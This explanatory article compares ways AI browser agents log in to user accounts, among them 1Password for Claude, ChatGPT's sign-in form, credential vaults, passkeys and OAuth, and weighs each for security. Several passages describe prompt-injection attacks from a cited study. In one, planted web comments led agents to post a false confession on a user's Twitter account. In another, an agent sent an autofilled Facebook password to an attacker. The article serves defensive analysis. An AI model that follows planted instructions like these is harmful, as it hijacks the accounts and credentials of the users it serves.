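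### Autofill with 1Password for Claude

A password manager can fill in the form for an agent much as it does for a person. 1Password for Claude does this for agents that control the user's browser. The account below comes from the two companies, which describe how the product works but report no tests of it. For Ines's errand, the steps would be:

1. Claude reaches the login page and asks 1Password for a login for library.example. It can add a short reason.
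2. The 1Password app shows Ines the request and the matching login. She approves it, picks another login or refuses, and confirms with her fingerprint.
3. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the username and password and submits the form.
4. 1Password checks the result. If the submission failed, it clears the fields.
5. Claude starts reading again and learns only whether the login succeeded.

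The pause protects the password from screenshots and from being read back, two of the gaps in browser-use. According to 1Password, Claude can see the title of each approved login, its username and the websites saved with it, but never the password or a one-time code. The password stays encrypted on Ines's Mac until 1Password fills it in, and it doesn't pass through Anthropic's servers. Like password managers generally, 1Password fills a login only on a page that matches the websites saved with it.

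Anthropic and 1Password describe the check in the fourth step differently. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says 1Password checks that no credentials were exposed on the page. 1Password describes a narrower check, which verifies that the submission happened and clears the values if it didn't.

1Password treats everything in Claude's request as an unproven claim. It uses the request to find matching logins and shows the text to Ines, but the text cannot release a password by itself. Ines has to judge the request, which is the weak point. An agent misled by planted text might ask for her bank login "to pay the library fine". If she agreed, the password would go only to the real bank, but the agent would then be logged in to her account.

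While Claude controls a browser tab, 1Password hides its suggestions there so that the agent can't click on them. This covers only 1Password's extension, so if Ines has also saved passwords in the browser, she would need to turn off the browser's autofill separately.

1Password keeps the approved login in memory, never on disk, and discards it when the task is complete or the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. But this does not log the browser out of the library account. Claude may still be logged in when it starts the next day's errand, and it could then use the account without asking Ines, because her approval is required only to release the password.

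Wang announced an earlier version of the product in October 2025 with Browserbase, a company that runs remote browsers for agents. In that version, the user's device sent the password through an encrypted channel to a 1Password extension in the remote browser.

### Letting the user log in

The user can also enter the password herself while the agent waits. This is the simplest design to understand, and OpenAI uses a version of it for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. At launch, the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites, and a task stopped when a site required a login, according to an older version of OpenAI's help page. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to August 25.

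ChatGPT's agent now pauses at a supported login page and shows the user a sign-in form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a second model first checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing. The user can look at the address, a preview of the form and the live page. The details she enters go to the remote browser without passing through the model, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. The password does reach a computer at OpenAI, whereas with 1Password for Claude it never reaches Anthropic.

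Ines can still enter her password on a forged page, as the agent would have done. If the agent follows the forged renewal link and asks her to log in, the request comes from an assistant she trusts, in the middle of a task she started. Her password manager probably can't help, because it would check ChatGPT's address instead of the library's. She would have to copy the password by hand and compare the addresses by eye.

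OpenAI also lets the user take control of the whole browser, for example when the agent gets stuck. But its statement that the model can't see the password is about passwords entered in the sign-in form, so the form is the safer choice for a login.

### Dots and Muse

Dots are OpenAI's "proactive personal assistants", which have their own computers and keep working between conversations. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's release notes, that since December 2, 2026 a dot can sign in to supported websites with a saved login once the user approves. The login can come from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone.

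OpenAI says that the model never sees the password when a user logs in through 1Password. The user picks the login in 1Password, checks the address there and approves. This restores the address check that is missing when the password is typed. But OpenAI's protections don't cover a password that someone pastes into the chat or leaves in a document, and it tells users never to paste one.

After a login, a dot stays signed in until the website's session expires. This is convenient for a task like checking on library books every morning, but it also gives an assistant that works unprompted lasting access to the account. OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Because the user enters the new password, it also stays out of the model's context.

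Meta's personal agent, Muse, may get a similar arrangement. In October 2026, 1Password announced a platform for personal agents and named Muse, Claude and OpenAI among those it was building with. Its product page describes the same sequence, in which the agent asks at the login screen and the user approves or refuses, but offers a waitlist for people whose agent isn't ready yet.

### Vaults that authenticate requests

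Autofill and placeholders still put a password in a web page. A vault can avoid the page if the service has an API. The agent's code names a connection, such as "GitHub", and sends a request without a credential. Trusted software outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the outgoing request only if it is going to the address saved for that connection.

This approach differs from browser-use in where the secret is kept. Code written by the model can't read a value that isn't in the code's process, its files or its copy of the request. Kenney and colleagues tested whether this holds for their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. On September 27, 2026, they ran code in the product's sandbox with one connection at a time, to GitHub or to FRED, a database of economic statistics.

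The researchers wrote down the expected result of each of 16 probes before running them. They called GitHub from code that contained no credential to show that the vault supplied one, and GitHub returned the account's identity. To look for leaks, they sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that require a login. The echoes contained no credential, and OpenAI's interface rejected the request because it lacked one. The researchers also searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, and found none.

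All 16 probes gave the expected result, but only one of the two connections worked. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault's settings put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues report this as a negative result and scored it separately from security. Their 16 successes include GitHub's working call but not FRED's failed one.

The failure also makes the FRED run weaker evidence about leaks. GitHub's response proved that the vault had attached a credential to the right request, so not finding the credential elsewhere was evidence that it hadn't leaked. FRED's response doesn't prove that the vault attached a credential to any request.

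With so few probes, the test can show that the design works in the cases tried, but not how often it would fail in general use. It didn't cover redirects, a compromised destination or tools that control a browser. The last omission matters most for Ines, because her library uses a login form, and adding a header to a request doesn't fill in a form.

### What a logged-in agent can still do

Once the library has accepted the password, the agent can act in Ines's account without knowing the password. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and leaves the agent's behaviour after login to the agent's maker. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) illustrated this risk by planting comments on a test website and asking agents to do ordinary jobs there, such as summarising a page. The comments presented the actions the attackers wanted as helpful steps towards the user's goal.

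One agent, working in the user's own browser where the user was already logged in to other sites, posted a false confession of theft on the user's Twitter account. OpenAI's Operator posted an embarrassing comment after the user asked it to handle a summary "end-to-end". The researchers found it much harder to get Operator to post without asking first when the request left out that phrase. A confirmation step can prevent misuse, but a user's casual wording may lead the agent to skip it.

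The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts, depending on the type of attack. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The underlying risk remains with newer models, because any agent that can renew Ines's books can also cancel her reservations. With some types of account, a hijacked agent could use the login to reset the password and lock the owner out.

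The browser determines which accounts are at risk. An agent in the user's everyday browser can reach every site where she is logged in. OpenAI's cloud browser has its own cookies and doesn't use the logins on her computer, so a planted comment can affect only the accounts she has logged in to there. Browser Use suggests that people who don't want an agent to type passwords give it a copy of a Chrome profile. But if Ines copied her everyday profile, the copy would probably include her email login. A new profile, logged in only to the library, would be safer.

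### Stolen session tokens

Hiding the password doesn't protect the session token that a login leaves in the browser. Gautam and colleagues cite a security company that found 111 malicious Chrome extensions, with over 32 million total downloads, that could take screenshots, record keystrokes and collect login tokens from cookies. A dummy password would have kept the real one from these extensions, but they could still have collected the cookie that the site sent back.

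Keeping a browser logged in for an agent gives a thief more time. Ines can clear the library's cookies in the settings of OpenAI's cloud browser, which OpenAI describes as signing her out. This deletes the browser's copy of the token, but if someone has already stolen the token, the library might keep accepting it until it expires, unless Ines also uses the library's logout button.

### Scripts that read the filled field

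Scripts on a genuine login page can also read the password from the field, whoever or whatever filled it in. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of 100,000 popular websites in which at least 2% to 3% of pages had trackers that collected passwords, perhaps often unintentionally. Attackers can also add a script to a genuine page or to the code libraries that sites load from elsewhere.

1Password acknowledges that it can't control what happens to a password once it is in the page. It submits the form immediately to shorten the exposure, but a script on the page could still read the password in that time.

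An agent, like a script, can be used to steal a password from the page. Shapira and colleagues got an agent working in a user's browser to uncover an autofilled Facebook password, which the user had never given it, and send it to their server. Pausing the agent while the password is filled in, as 1Password for Claude does, should prevent this. Using a dummy password would prevent theft by either a script or an agent, because the real password is never in the page, but it requires a browser that can replace the dummy with the real one.

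### Passkeys

A login without a password leaves nothing for an agent to type or repeat. With a passkey, the user's device or a hardware key holds the secret. OpenAI tells its users that a fingerprint, face scan, PIN or touch protects it.

If Ines's library accepted passkeys, the agent could open the login page in her browser and wait while she touched the sensor. A passkey works only on the site it was created for, so she wouldn't have to check the address, but she would have to be there for each login. Once she had logged in, the browser would hold a session token, with the same risks as after any other login. 1Password for Claude doesn't yet support passkeys, so she couldn't use it to approve a passkey login the way she can approve a password.

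### Delegated access with OAuth

Services can issue limited access tokens through OAuth. If the library supported it, connecting an agent would take four steps:

1. The agent's maker sends Ines to the library's own login page.
2. She logs in there and sees what the agent is asking for, such as permission to view and renew loans.
3. If she agrees, the library issues an access token that covers only those actions.
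4. The harness attaches the token to the agent's requests, and the library checks it each time.

The model doesn't need to see the password or the token. The main advantage over the other designs is that the library enforces the limits even if a planted comment has misled the agent. With autofill, the agent gets the same full login that Ines would have, so these limits don't apply.

This depends on the service offering narrow permissions and checking them. OpenAI tells developers who connect services to ChatGPT to check permissions on every call and reject expired tokens. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and individual OAuth access instead of a shared administrator's token. Storing a token in a vault doesn't narrow its permissions, so an agent allowed to delete files can still delete the wrong ones.

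According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, ChatGPT's connected apps, such as Google Drive and Outlook, use OAuth permissions. OpenAI advises people to use a connected app instead of the cloud browser when the app can do the job.

### Setup, approvals and site support

| Design | Setup | What the user does at login | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in browser-use | A developer registers each password and its address | Nothing | Sites with an ordinary login form |
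| 1Password for Claude | A Mac, two desktop apps, two browser extensions and paid plans | Approves the request | Sites that take a password or one-time code |
| Sign-in form in ChatGPT | A paid ChatGPT plan | Types the password | Supported sites that admit automated browsers |
| Dummy password | A modified browser | Nothing extra | 97% of the login sites tested |
| Vault | Someone configures each service | Nothing, unless the developer adds approvals | Services with an interface for programs |
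| Passkey | The user registers one at each site | Touches a sensor or enters a PIN | Sites that accept passkeys |
| OAuth | The user connects each service once | Nothing until the access ends | Services that offer it |

Whether an agent can log in this way often depends on the site. 1Password warns that "Sign with Google" and similar buttons may not work with Claude. If the right login doesn't appear, it tells users to check that the saved address exactly matches the login page and to edit it if necessary. Editing the address would solve the problem of a library with three official addresses, but an attacker could exploit it by convincing Ines that the library's site had moved. If she added the false address to the saved login, 1Password would treat the fake page as a match.

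Some websites block automated browsers, however the user logs in. OpenAI notes that a site may block ChatGPT's browser even when the same page works on the user's own computer.

How often Ines has to approve a login depends mostly on how long the library keeps her logged in. If it logs her out every day, an agent that checks her books each morning needs about 30 approvals a month, and she has to be awake to give each one. If the login lasts 30 days, as NIST allows for accounts with only a password, one approval is enough, but the agent can then use the account all month without asking again. Placeholders need no approvals, so they are the easiest choice for work that runs overnight, but no one is there to notice if the agent logs in for the wrong reason.
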